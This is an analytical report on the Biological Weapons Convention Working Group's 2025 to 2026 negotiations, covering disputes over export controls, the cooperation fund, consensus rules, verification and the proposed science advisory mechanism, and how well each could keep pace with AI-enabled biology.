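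During those 28 months the Working Group met for 35 days over five sessions, so the leading model changed about once for every two days of negotiation. No Review Conference took place. The only other regular occasion for governments to respond together is the BWC Meeting of States Parties. The Ninth Review Conference allotted it three days a year, but in December 2025 it met for only one.

This comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and greater general ability does not necessarily mean greater biological danger. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* for spring 2026 reported "steady, incremental progress" in AI-enabled biological tools since its previous edition in March. Protein design tools had continued to improve, and AI coding agents had made computational biology more accessible. This progress is a reason to review the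 subject at least once a year, but it does not suggest that the danger changes fundamentally every seven weeks.

Advances in biology outpaced the treaty's meetings before AI did. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen points, and the BWC's experts took up genome editing as a special subject six years later. News can now reach the meetings much faster. If Meyer was referring to the bacteriophage experiment when he spoke in August 2026, he mentioned it 11 days after *Science* published it. Decisions take longer, because any measure in response must wait for the 2027 Review Conference and, Meyer warned, might have to wait until 2032.

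The treaty's ban largely keeps pace with AI because it is defined by purpose. It applies to next year's models as fully as to this year's, without amendment. But the shared understanding of what the ban requires in practice does go out of date, including which safeguards count as "necessary" for a model that can help with laboratory work. The draft of October 2025 leaves that judgement to each government.

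Meyer complained about the difference in speed in December 2025, in an interview carried in The Tribune's *Science evolves at the speed of light, diplomats move slowly*: "Science evolves at the speed of light, while diplomats move very slowly." But he said the biggest gap in the governance of biological weapons lay in "the international situation". He explained that delegations arrive with strong national positions, which are tied to the current polarisation in foreign policy. More frequent meetings would not remove that obstacle.

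## Where do the current negotiations stand, and what holds them up?

As of 4 December 2026, three days before the Working Group's final session, delegations have provisionally accepted most of a draft report but have adopted none of it. The remaining disputes, which take up little of the text, concern export controls and sanctions, money for a cooperation fund, the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and the legal form of any future verification. None is mainly about AI, but they are holding up the scientific body that would study it.

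### The bargain over Article X

Several of the disputes stem from Article X, which covers peaceful exchange and also requires states to apply the treaty without hampering economic or technological development. The article does not specify how much a state must share, or with whom. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, note that without a protocol or institution to support it, each state party decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance.

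Suppose a laboratory wants to import equipment for making vaccines, and the exporting government refuses a licence because the equipment could also produce a weapon. The importing government can argue that the refusal breaches Article X. The exporting government can reply that Article III forbids it to help another state make weapons, and that it must judge the risk itself. Both arguments have a basis in the treaty, and no tribunal exists to choose between them. Governments have held these opposing views for decades, according to CBW Events, and every Review Conference spends much time on them without finding a text that pleases everyone.

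Sanctions, which diplomats in Geneva discuss as "unilateral coercive measures", make the argument harder to settle. Iran, Cuba and Belarus, which have spent years under Western sanctions, want the report to address obstacles to cooperation. Exporting countries do not want others to use a biological weapons treaty to challenge their sanctions or licensing decisions.

The two proposed mechanisms, one for scientific review and one for cooperation under Article X, advance together or not at all. CBW Events reports that a promise to create some mechanism for Article X was key to getting consensus at the Ninth Review Conference in 2022. If the states most interested in scientific review got their mechanism first, they would have less reason to make concessions on cooperation, and developing countries know this. In August 2026, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms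 would mirror each other.

The cooperation mechanism would have three main parts: an Advisory Group open to all states parties, a small Steering Group to oversee the work, and a fund to pay for projects. Italy (2024) supported most of an early outline but warned that an advisory group would make the system more rigid and its decisions less effective. The Advisory Group stayed in the draft and is now the proposed forum for discussing export denials.

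In *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Guthrie of CBW Events suggests judging the mechanism by whether it brings in money that would not otherwise have been available. If it only redirects existing funds, he argues, it will have been a paper exercise. He found it striking how seldom delegates asked how to attract new funding, and thought many of the amendments came from people who had never worked on a development project.

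Access to AI tools could easily become part of this argument. The draft's transfer language covers "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials", which on an ordinary reading would include a biological design tool or the weights of an AI model. A government whose scientists could not obtain such a tool could complain in the same terms as one refused laboratory equipment. But no delegation mentioned AI when the plenary debated this text at its morning meetings on 20 and 21 August, according to the United Nations transcripts.

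### From the failed attempt of 2024 to the ninth session

In December 2024, when Russia stopped the plan for a Special Conference on the two mechanisms, delegations were also still divided over the cooperation mechanism. The draft added decision-making steps for any state party three or more years behind on its BWC payments, and CBW Events reports concerns that this would prevent some countries from benefiting. Delegates also wanted a fair and transparent way to choose the Steering Group, but struggled to find one that everyone would consider politically unbiased.

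The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) scheduled another three weeks of talks for 2025. By the first session, in August, delegations had the chair's rolling text to work from but were still debating basic questions. Some wanted all states parties to pay for the cooperation fund through assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares set by a formula. Others wanted voluntary contributions or a mixture. Delegations also disagreed about whether the Advisory Group could make decisions, though they seemed to agree that it could not have more power than the annual Meeting of States Parties.

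The December 2025 session was supposed to finish the report. Delegates had reached only page 15 of the chair's 29-page draft by the end of the fourth day's plenary, even with an evening session earlier in the week, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). They held another evening session that night and were starting page 21 when the meeting closed on Friday. About half the text was provisionally agreed, and the revised draft had grown to 33 pages.

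Guthrie attributed much of the delay to repetition. He wrote that Iran kept proposing amendments reflecting positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions, which reopened discussions where everyone's views were already clear.

The annual meeting collapsed on its first day the following week, which gave the chair, Ambassador Meyer, extra time for more consultations. He used the room and interpreters that the United Nations had already paid for. Belgium objected that its experts had gone home. Meyer suggested that they follow online, but Russia blocked this because the talks were informal (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

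The additional session in February 2026 gave the Group momentum but no extra meeting days, because its five days came from the time planned for August. Delegates agreed on a package of four paragraphs that would combine three existing or proposed online tools for offering and requesting help in a single portal. Voluntary contributions would pay for setting it up, and assessed contributions for running it. The Pakistani diplomat who brokered the package said it left everyone "equally unhappy". On the fourth day, Russia called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, a description the chair firmly rejected, according to CBW Events.

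Roughly monthly informal talks followed, and many more paragraphs turned yellow. The table shows the progress that the chair and the ISU reported.

| Date | Share of the text | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Green |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green |
| 20 August 2026 | 91.8% | "Agreed" text |
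| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

### Why the percentages can mislead

The figures count different things. On the last afternoon of the August session, Meyer first said that 93.1 per cent of the text was green. He later gave figures of 93.5 per cent for green and yellow text together and 98.2 per cent including bracketed text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The highest figure therefore includes text still in dispute. Iran then congratulated the chair on "greening 95%" of the report.

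A percentage also gives a long, uncontroversial paragraph more weight than a short phrase that the whole deal might depend on. The words "by consensus" barely affect the count but could determine whether one government can stop the new bodies from acting.

Delegations can also agree to a paragraph by postponing its hardest part. On 21 August they accepted two paragraphs on the science mechanism but left the words "by consensus" in brackets to settle later. In February they agreed to a paragraph on enlarging the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) but left the number of new staff blank.

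Meyer told delegates on 20 August that he had "no doubt" they would also reopen some of the green text in December. After delegations refused to confirm yellow paragraphs on the session's opening day, he had asked them why they had accepted wording in the informal talks that they could not accept in the plenary.

The figures show that delegations disagree on much less than they did a year ago. But progress slowed as they reached the harder questions. The green share rose by only 2.5 percentage points between the second and fifth days of the August session, although delegates spent most of that time in small groups working on the open paragraphs.

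### Export controls and sanctions

Meyer asked India and Norway to find a compromise on transfers. They relied heavily on language from earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention because governments would find it harder to reject words they had already accepted. On 21 August delegations agreed to one of their provisions, which urges states to avoid hampering economic or technological development and peaceful biological cooperation.

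Delegations could not agree on the next provision, which calls on states to ensure that their national transfer rules are consistent with the treaty. Iran, Cuba, China and Belarus wanted the provision to mention Article X by name because it is in the section on cooperation. The United States, France, Germany and Japan objected that singling out one article would give it too much weight. According to the United Nations transcript, Meyer repeatedly said that the treaty as a whole already includes all its articles.

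The addition would change little legally. France said it had trouble understanding how a rule could be consistent with the whole treaty but not with Article X. In practice, though, a government refused a licence could quote the sentence as evidence that other states recognised its complaint, which would explain why the two sides have argued so long over a few words.

Their attempts to compromise added more disputed text. On 20 August the United States proposed an extra provision recognising that national controls on transfers help prevent the spread of biological weapons. China then asked for a reference to Article X to balance it. The next day the United States offered to accept that reference if the report also encouraged states to use Article X assistance to help carry out the whole treaty, including Article III.

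Cuba said this would open a "Pandora's box", and China denied any direct link between the two articles. Iran responded by proposing its own paragraph, which would discourage states from using Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes, and said the wording came from the Seventh Review Conference. Meyer, who had compared such additions to decorations on a Christmas tree, sent everyone back to the small groups.

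Mali preferred the version without Article X, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo also wanted to keep the general reference to the treaty. The day before, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia had asked to return to the facilitators' original text. The dispute is therefore not simply between rich exporters and poor importers. Uganda argued for broad wording because a country that receives emergency help under Article VII during an outbreak also needs sound rules for transfers, and a sentence tied to Article X might not cover that case.

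The second part of the Indian and Norwegian proposal would let states discuss the problem regularly in the cooperation mechanism's Advisory Group. They could share national reports and experience, consider how to overcome difficulties, and produce a factual report. Importing states could use these discussions to raise refused licences, but no one would gain the power to overturn a refusal.

Delegations argued over almost every important word. Australia wanted the group to discuss "challenges" to cooperation, while Cuba, Iran and Belarus insisted on keeping "obstacles", which suggests more strongly that somebody put them there. The United States wanted to replace "should" with "may" so that the group could choose whether to write a report, while Iran wanted "will". By the end of the session, neither "may", "should" nor "will" had enough support.

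India's representative said that even a reasonable text might fail because many governments could not be seen to give way on this subject without knowing what they would gain elsewhere in the report. A delegation may therefore refuse a sentence it could accept, so that it can trade its agreement for more later.

### Who may pay into the cooperation fund

Under the original plan, all states parties would have paid assessed contributions to the fund. Negotiators made the contributions voluntary to seek consensus, and India pointed to this concession in August when delegates asked for further changes to suit donors. India had proposed a compromise in which assessed contributions would cover the mechanism's basic structure and meetings, and a voluntary fund would pay for projects. It wanted states to calculate their voluntary shares from the UN's scale of assessments to make the fund's income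 more predictable.

The current dispute is over whether donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, charities and international organisations, may contribute to the treaty's fund. In August the United States objected to text that would allow this, while every other delegation that spoke in the plenary favoured a wider pool of donors. CBW Events wrote that the United States had not explained its concerns clearly and appeared to have changed its policy. In the closed talks, one delegation, which the facilitators did not name, argued that only countries bound by the treaty should pay into the fund.

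That argument has some merit, because a donor with no treaty obligations could influence which projects go ahead. But excluding outside donors could cost the fund a lot of money. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. India's earlier proposal would have addressed the concern with less loss of funding, by keeping outside donations in a separate part of the fund.

Canada and South Africa, which led the talks on the fund, tried putting states parties and other donors in separate paragraphs. States parties would approve outside contributions, possibly through a written silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Some delegations saw this as a useful safeguard. Others pointed out that it could let a government block a donation without everyone knowing which government was responsible.

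The split did not help much. According to the United Nations transcript of 19 August, Meyer asked the plenary to accept a sentence encouraging states parties to contribute to the fund. Niger said it did not object to such contributions but refused, because it feared that agreeing to this sentence first would limit the fund to money from states parties. Germany also wanted the two questions settled together.

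Delegations also disagree about donors' rights. In February they discussed letting a state party observe the Steering Group if it gave more than 10 per cent of the annual target, with a threshold of 20 per cent for other donors. Supporters thought donors would give more if they could see how the mechanism spent their money. Critics said the arrangement would give donors too much influence, and Russia repeated its objection to observers speaking at BWC meetings. By August there was support for deleting the disputed paragraph and starting again, but the facilitators reported on the last day that they had found no consensus.

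### Consensus and the annual meeting

Delegations accept that the Working Group must decide by consensus, but disagree about whether the bodies it proposes should do the same. Supporters of consensus argued in February that it is the basis of multilateral diplomacy. Consensus also protects governments that expect to be outvoted. Others replied that it gives each government a veto. Guthrie cited the end of the protocol talks in 2001 as an example of such a veto.

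Russia has defended the consensus requirement most visibly. On 21 August, after long talks in its small group, Pakistan presented a new version of a paragraph on the science mechanism. Russia asked for brackets around the whole paragraph because both of the paragraph's sentences depended on the principle of consensus. Germany then asked for brackets around the words "by consensus", and Russia in turn asked to restore the chair's earlier text. Pakistan withdrew its version, so the draft went back to the earlier text.

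The argument for consensus is stronger for political decisions than for scientific findings, because findings do not bind governments and experts who disagree can explain why. In February, many of the delegations that had wanted consensus reports from the scientists accepted that a report could record different views. Allowing this would address most of both sides' concerns, but it would not settle who can block an appointment or a new study.

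Meyer also set aside the role of the annual Meeting of States Parties, which some governments want to oversee the mechanisms between Review Conferences. Without that oversight, a Review Conference that failed to agree on appointments might leave a mechanism idle for five years. Russia has resisted giving the meeting new functions. When delegates agreed in August on how to replace an expert who leaves, Russia accepted the text except for the words that would have given the annual meeting a role.

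Supporters can cite the 2017 precedent. But whatever powers the report gives the annual meeting, it would have difficulty overseeing anything until states resolve the dispute with Russia over observers.

### Verification and transparency

Delegations broadly agree that the 2027 Review Conference should create another working group, open to all states parties, to discuss compliance and verification. They have had more trouble agreeing on what the group may aim for. The chair's draft repeated a phrase from the 2022 mandate, "possible legally-binding measures", which negotiators had chosen to leave the question open. Some delegations dislike the word "possible" because they believe only binding verification can work. Others want a mixture of binding and voluntary measures.

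In February the Dutch facilitator consulted delegations and concluded that the chair's original paragraph was still the best basis for agreement. The United States still questioned the phrase in August, and India asked that any verification arrangements apply equally to all states parties. The facilitator still called the legal form a challenge on the fourth day, and CBW Events did not report a solution before the session ended.

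Delegations also disagree about which obligations a verification system should cover. The United States proposed limiting the new group to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, and others wanted to include Article X. If verification covered Article X, states could treat a refused export licence as a possible breach of the treaty, so exporting countries have a strong reason to resist.

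A third dispute was over whether the new group should discuss a list of biological agents and toxins. Some delegations considered this very important and others wanted to remove it. On 21 August the Netherlands offered three short provisions modelled on Article I. Under them, the group would discuss the activities that the article prohibits; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. The plenary accepted the text immediately. Delegations that want lists can still propose them under the second provision, but the report would not commit anyone to a list.

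Peru brokered a similar trade on the yearly declarations known as confidence-building measures. Russia wanted the report to say that states should consider proposals already made, including its own for declarations about military laboratories abroad. Other countries wanted recognition for voluntary transparency exercises. In February some delegations had said the report should list both kinds of proposal or neither. Peru's text mentioned both, and the plenary accepted it in August.

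These two agreements show that negotiators can still resolve old disputes, but both compromises were mostly about what states would discuss later. It is harder to avoid deciding who may pay into a fund or whether one government can block a report, because the new bodies could not operate without those decisions.

### Which governments are holding things up

Guthrie wrote before the August session that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the talks, and named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections at recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries had met the week before and announced closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. The record of the 2024 and 2025 sessions supports Guthrie's account, as Russia stopped the Special Conference and Iran slowed the reading of the draft.

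By August 2026 the United States was also causing difficulties. Besides its position on donors, it alone did not join a consensus on geographical and gender representation in the science mechanism. In February it had wanted to remove all references to either. Spain, Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo defended this language on the session's last day. Uganda, which has many disease outbreaks, said it would be shocked if experts discussed problems that affect it without including people from countries like it.

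Iran and Russia cooperated on some points. Iran withdrew one of its proposals on 19 August so that a paragraph on scientific reporting could turn green, and Russia supported the chair's plan to separate states parties from other donors. Most delegations are willing to compromise on something, but few want to do so before seeing what the others will concede.

Turnover among diplomats has added to the problem. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations helped diplomats learn how scientific advice works. Guthrie estimated that by February 2026 only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part in the negotiations. Newer delegates may have inherited their government's position without knowing why it had accepted a particular compromise.

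### The last session and the 2027 conference

The tenth session will run from 7 to 11 December in the Tempus Building at the United Nations in Geneva. UNODA's timetable allows 30 hours of meetings. The building is less convenient for parallel talks than the one delegates used in August, which had several small meeting rooms one floor below. The facilitators planned to continue consulting through the autumn, but the outcome of the negotiations is unknown.

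In his last speech to the Working Group before leaving Geneva, in August, Leonardo Bencini, president of the 2022 Review Conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said delegations would be back where they were in 2021, before the conference that created the Group, because they would not repeat the work they had done since. He was still optimistic, and thought an agreement was beginning to take shape, mainly on the two mechanisms. He said delegations had come close to establishing them in 2022 but had not been ready.

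Bencini had an obvious interest in encouraging delegates to protect what his conference had achieved, but Guthrie reached a similar conclusion. He found it hard to see what the 2027 Review Conference could produce after a failure, since many governments would not want to spend another four years on a process that might lead nowhere. He also noted that negotiators often make their final compromises only when time is very short. That gives some reason for hope, though he acknowledged that other negotiations have failed because too much was left for the last few days.

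Even if the Group adopts its report, the new bodies must wait for the Review Conference. The Meeting of States Parties is due to set the dates of that conference when it convenes from 14 to 16 December. The dispute over observers could cut the December meeting short again, but the shortened meetings of the past three years still scheduled the following year's sessions.

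## Would a scientific advisory body let the treaty keep up with AI?

The proposed science and technology advisory mechanism would be the treaty's first standing body of experts. Its members would follow new science, work out what it means for the treaty and report to the states parties. They could study AI as soon as governments assigned them the topic. Delegations have not finished negotiating the rules that would determine how quickly and frankly the experts could report.

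### Who would sit on it

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 contains the basic design for the advisory body, which delegations have since adjusted but not replaced. Every state party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of its assigned topics. A Reporting Committee, small enough to draft a report, would consider the same topics at two three-day meetings and add findings and recommendations. One chair and two vice-chairs would run both bodies.

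Working groups of up to 15 people could each study a single question for a fixed period. This part of the design suits AI best because the groups could include people from outside the two standing bodies and invite contributions from companies and universities.

The committee's members would come from universities, research institutions, biological companies and defence organisations, and would serve as individuals. States have found it hard to agree on who should choose them. In August 2025 the chair proposed a procedure based on those used for the advisory bodies of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. States nominate candidates for both bodies and a senior official selects the members after consultations, according to CBW Events, but the BWC has no such official.

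By February 2026 delegations were moving towards a process in which the mechanism's chair would compile a list from the nominations, in consultation with states parties, and the Review Conference would adopt the list as a package. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) notes that this is circular, because the chair would have to compile the list before the conference, but there can be no chair until the conference has created the mechanism. The first round of appointments would probably need a one-off arrangement.

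Money also affects who can take part. Delegations agreed in February that assessed contributions would pay for committee members to participate, while temporary groups could draw on both assessed and voluntary money. The October 2025 draft has no similar provision for Review Group experts, so their governments would presumably pay for their travel. That draft would have let the experts attend online, but in August 2026 delegations agreed that both bodies would hold their formal meetings in person in Geneva, which will cost distant and poorer countries more. The committee could still meet informally online.

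### What delegations agreed in August

Delegations settled much of the mechanism's structure at the August 2026 session, though only provisionally, like the rest of the draft report.

| Subject | Provisionally agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Annual reports to states parties and a five-year compilation for the Review Conference | Whether experts must adopt their reports by consensus |
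| Topics | The main paragraph on what the Review Group discusses | How far the annual Meeting of States Parties may direct the work |
| Temporary working groups | Groups set up for a specific time, with 60 days' notice that members can agree to shorten | How consensus rules would apply to them |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 members, appointed by the Review Conference, with a procedure for filling vacancies | Wording on geography and gender |
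| Chair and vice-chairs | Most of the paragraph on their appointment | Two bracketed phrases, one about consensus |
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing reported | Whether experts must declare them, and what follows if they don't |

The agreement on annual reports matters most for AI, and delegations nearly failed to reach it. On 18 August they confirmed a paragraph under which the committee would prepare an annual report "for consideration by the Review Conference". Several delegations had thought those words were still in brackets. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, records Britain's objection that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference. Delegations reopened the paragraph, and the chair,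 Ambassador Meyer, complained that they had lost half an hour for nothing.

A small group led by Pakistan found the solution the next day. According to CBW Events' *A clustering of issues* (2026), the Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. This satisfies Russia's reading of Article XII without making governments wait for the information.

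Governments would control the agenda. Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could assign specific topics within them. The experts could propose topics but not adopt them alone. Several delegations wanted to delete "by consensus" because they thought the Working Group should not dictate how a Review Conference operates. Deleting it might make little difference, since Review Conferences already work by consensus. One government could therefore keep AI off the list of themes in 2027, although a broad theme that includes AI, such as "emerging and converging technologies", would be harder to oppose.

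A government could also end the mechanism later. In August, delegations agreed that each Review Conference would review the mechanism's work and "decide on the renewal of its mandate", leaving only the words "by consensus" unsettled. In February, some delegations had preferred that it continue until a conference decided to stop it. If renewal requires a positive decision, a single objection in 2032 could end the mechanism even if almost every other government wanted to keep it.

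### Must the experts agree?

In August 2025, delegations were debating what consensus means in a scientific report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). The draft issued that October required both standing bodies to adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Under this approach, experts who disagree about the science need only agree that the report describes their disagreement fairly.

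CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) calls the result a "some say this, some say that" report. Suppose the committee studied AI tools that design viral genomes. All 25 members might agree that such tools had produced working viruses that infect bacteria. Seventeen might expect similar success with more complex viruses within a few years, while the other eight might think this unlikely because developers had left the relevant data out of training. A useful report would give both forecasts, the reasons for each and the evidence that would change either group's mind. Governments would learn much more from this than from a compromise sentence saying that AI presents both risks and opportunities.

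Governments nominate the experts, so if reports record divergent views, a government could press its nominee to present a national position as a minority scientific opinion. Requiring evidence for each view would make this easier to spot. An expert could also block a report by objecting to how it describes the majority's view. Letting the chair issue the report with such objections attached would prevent this, but it would depart from the consensus rule that Russia has defended.

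Delegations also disagree about how much a report should contain. In the February debate, some spoke of "substantive" reports and others of "factual" ones. Nobody defined the terms, but Guthrie of CBW Events took "substantive" to mean reports with conclusions and recommendations, and "factual" to mean shorter summaries of the discussion. A summary of what 25 specialists said about AI would be of limited use to a delegate without technical training if it left out their conclusions.

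Guthrie thought many of the delegates who spoke clearly had no direct experience of scientific advice. In his view, they tended to imagine that officials ask a question, experts answer it and officials then act. In practice, he wrote, the wording of the question can strongly influence the answer, and experts may know something important that the people asking do not. Officials would learn more by asking the mechanism how much current AI systems add to different users' ability to make biological weapons than by asking whether AI can make them. Rules that prescribe the form of every report could make it harder for experts to correct a badly framed question.

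### Geography and conflicts of interest

Most delegations that have spoken on the subject want the text to require a fair geographical spread of experts. On 18 August Niger proposed describing the membership as "reflecting equitable geographical representation". The earlier phrase, "with due reflection of", required only an effort, and Niger wanted to require an outcome. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that many delegations supported Niger's change from "distribution" to "representation". The United States, the only delegation outside the consensus, wanted all such language removed but gave no reason in that debate.

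One possible argument for the American position is that a committee of 25 needs the best available specialists, and many of the best specialists in frontier AI models work in a few countries. But the committee also needs to understand disease surveillance and hospitals, because they affect what an AI-assisted attack could do. Panama argued on 21 August that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities, and that the committee might overlook the problems of regions not represented on it. A temporary group could supply any missing AI expertise without changing the balance of the committee.

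Pakistan proposed new wording on geography and gender on the last day. Spain objected that it weakened the reference to gender balance, and the facilitator asked only that the text stay in the draft for further work. Iran has supported geographical representation but prefers "equal opportunities for participation of men and women" to "gender balance", so the dispute is not limited to the United States.

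The argument over conflicts of interest is less prominent but may matter more for AI, because many people with direct knowledge of the leading models work for the companies that sell them. The October 2025 draft required experts to disclose any conflict to the chair, who could ask them to step aside from the matter. By August 2026 the text called only for a statement to the ISU. Germany noted that it no longer included earlier language on the consequences.

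Meyer asked what would happen if an expert lied. The group might blame the expert or the nominating government, but the draft provided no penalty for either. Russia thought the nominating state's good faith was a sufficient guarantee and feared that others would use unfounded accusations to block experts. India suggested making the statements voluntary, which Panama opposed. France wanted experts to make a declaration before appointment, and Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout their terms.

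Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said that scientists routinely declare their interests and that a declaration is not a punishment. The United States added that experienced people often have connections, which governments need to know about to judge their advice. Disclosure suits AI better than exclusion, because excluding everyone with links to a developer would remove much of the expertise. But a government should know if an expert who gives reassuring advice about a company owns shares in it. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, noted that a false one can damage an expert's reputation and future funding, so declarations have some force even without a formal penalty.

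### The chemical weapons board as a model

Negotiators have borrowed heavily from the Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation. The board has 25 members who serve as individuals, and it uses temporary working groups for specialised subjects, including one on AI that began work in 2025. That group is the closest existing parallel to what a BWC group on AI might do, because chemists also use AI to predict the properties of new molecules.

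Delegations have drawn different lessons from the board's record. Poland's delegate called the board really successful and reported never having seen a state abuse its conflict-of-interest rules to question a member's impartiality. Those rules invite members to report one another's conflicts. India's delegate said experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have raised concerns about politicising such disclosures. Neither gave a detailed case in the August debate.

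The board also has the OPCW's support. It advises the Director-General, who passes its findings to governments with a response and has technical staff to follow them up. The BWC's experts would report directly to governments, with help from the ISU's few staff. Explaining science to diplomats, which speakers at UNIDIR's August dialogues called for, would add to their work. The October 2025 draft assigned three new posts to the science mechanism in one place, but elsewhere it listed three for all the ISU's extra duties combined. Delegations have since left the number blank.

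Even with these advantages, decisions under the chemical treaty can lag far behind the advice. By 2018 the board considered that technical discussion was exhausted on the use in law enforcement of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The treaty's members did not decide until December 2021 that spraying such chemicals for that purpose was inconsistent with the treaty. They needed a vote to do it, whereas a BWC decision would have required consensus.

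The BWC's design also differs in giving every state a seat in the Review Group. A single small committee would be cheaper and quicker, but governments without a member on it might distrust its findings. A body open to every state would have more legitimacy but would struggle to write a precise report in four days. Combining the two is a reasonable compromise, provided the large body does not have to approve every sentence the small one writes.

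### How fast could it respond?

Suppose the Tenth Review Conference creates the mechanism in mid-December 2027 and finds a way to appoint the first chair and committee immediately. Governments then have 60 days to name their Review Group experts, and the group first meets in March 2028. On 3 April 2028, a research team publishes an AI tool with a design ability that no earlier tool had.

The chair consults the committee and proposes a temporary working group on 17 April. The October 2025 draft requires a written silence procedure for this but does not set its length. If the procedure lasts four weeks, it ends on 15 May. The chair proposes members on 29 May, and a second silence procedure ends on 26 June. With 60 days' notice, the group first meets on 25 August, or sooner if its members agree. It could report to the Meeting of States Parties in December 2028, eight months after publication.

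If any state objects, or nobody provides the money, the subject follows the ordinary cycle. If it lies outside the topics already assigned and governments do not add it until the December 2028 meeting, the Review Group takes it up in March 2029, the committee studies it at its two meetings that year, and states parties receive the report in December 2029.

| | Present arrangement | Ordinary cycle | Temporary working group |
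|---|---|---|---|
| Experts begin work | No standing body to do so | March 2029 | August 2028 |
| States parties receive an assessment | No requirement for one | December 2029 | December 2028 |
| Review Conference can decide | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Annual meeting can decide, if given the power | December 2028 | December 2029, with advice | December 2028, with advice |

Both routes could take longer. Germany pointed out on 18 August that the committee might finish its work after the Review Group had met. If the committee's findings have to pass through the Review Group, they could then wait several months for its next meeting. But if the 2027 conference had already assigned a broad enough topic, the committee could start at its first meeting in 2028 without a special group.

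Under the present arrangement, a government can still raise a new capability at the next meeting, as Meyer did with AI-designed viruses in August 2026. But nobody has to assess the claim, and delegates may first hear about the capability from its developer or a rival government. After the Working Group holds its final session this month, even an annual discussion of science will depend on what the 2027 conference decides.

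The mechanism would therefore produce a shared assessment sooner, but it would not speed up a collective decision. The leading AI model changes every few weeks, so even a report completed in eight months would be out of date if it focused on particular products. It would stay relevant longer if it described what a class of tools allows different users to do and which safeguards still work.

### Would the advice change anything?

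The experts could only advise. Under the October 2025 draft, the mechanism is "not intended to possess decision-making authority", and a government could ignore a report it dislikes. The chemical board's experience shows that even clear advice may not lead to quick agreement.

Governments could still use the advice individually. Article IV already obliges each of them to take necessary measures at home, and many lack the staff to judge which measures AI has made necessary. An independent report could help a health or interior ministry decide whether to restrict a tool without waiting until 2032. It would also make inaction harder to defend, because a government could no longer say it had not been told about a risk. These benefits depend on officials reading the report, and the record of the yearly confidence-building declarations gives some reason to doubt that they would.

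A more serious weakness is that companies hold much of the best evidence, and the draft gives experts no power to demand test results, see internal records or test systems that the public cannot use. A committee limited to published work would often assess models that developers had already replaced.

Companies could help voluntarily by letting their staff join the committee or a temporary group, and closed sessions might make them more willing to share results they would not publish. A company could still present only its favourable tests. The experts could reduce this problem by putting the same questions to every major developer and recording who declined to answer. Even without private data, the experts could compare the published studies and tell governments which claims the evidence supports.

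A published report could also help someone trying to build a weapon if it explained exactly which AI tools had removed which obstacles, and an official assessment would be more trustworthy than scattered claims on the internet. The October 2025 draft keeps the experts' deliberations closed and forbids them to use what they learn for purposes contrary to the treaty. But it allows their findings to go online and has no procedure for removing dangerous detail first.

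The experts could publish conclusions about the level of risk and the safeguards needed but leave out methods, which most policy decisions don't require. A restricted annex would offer limited protection, because the report goes to all 189 states parties, some of which suspect others of running weapons programmes. The draft provides only that findings "may be posted online", so the experts could withhold some material. They would still need a rule on who decides what to withhold, or a government could call a finding dangerous simply because it was embarrassing.

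## Could AI be used to verify compliance?

The United States has suggested using AI to check whether governments comply with the BWC. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump promised an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" to help enforce the treaty, with the United States leading the work. As of 4 December 2026, the US government does not appear to have published a description of the system, a budget, a timetable or any trial results.

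### From the General Assembly to Geneva

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. He claimed that many countries were continuing dangerous research into biological weapons and man-made pathogens. He also blamed the coronavirus pandemic on reckless experiments, The Washington Times (2025) reported that day, although the pandemic's origin is still disputed.

The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, compares the scripted and improvised parts of the speech. Trump seemed to be reading when he announced the system, so Zanders assumes the whole administration had endorsed that sentence. Trump then improvised about the promise and dangers of AI in general, but added nothing about verification. Zanders also repeats an unconfirmed Geneva rumour that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had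 pressed for the passage late in the drafting, which would help explain why no background paper came with it.

The public heard nothing more for over two months. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the Working Group's December 2025 session, though its Geneva mission briefed several delegations a few days beforehand. One person who attended told Zanders that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but had no concrete vision.

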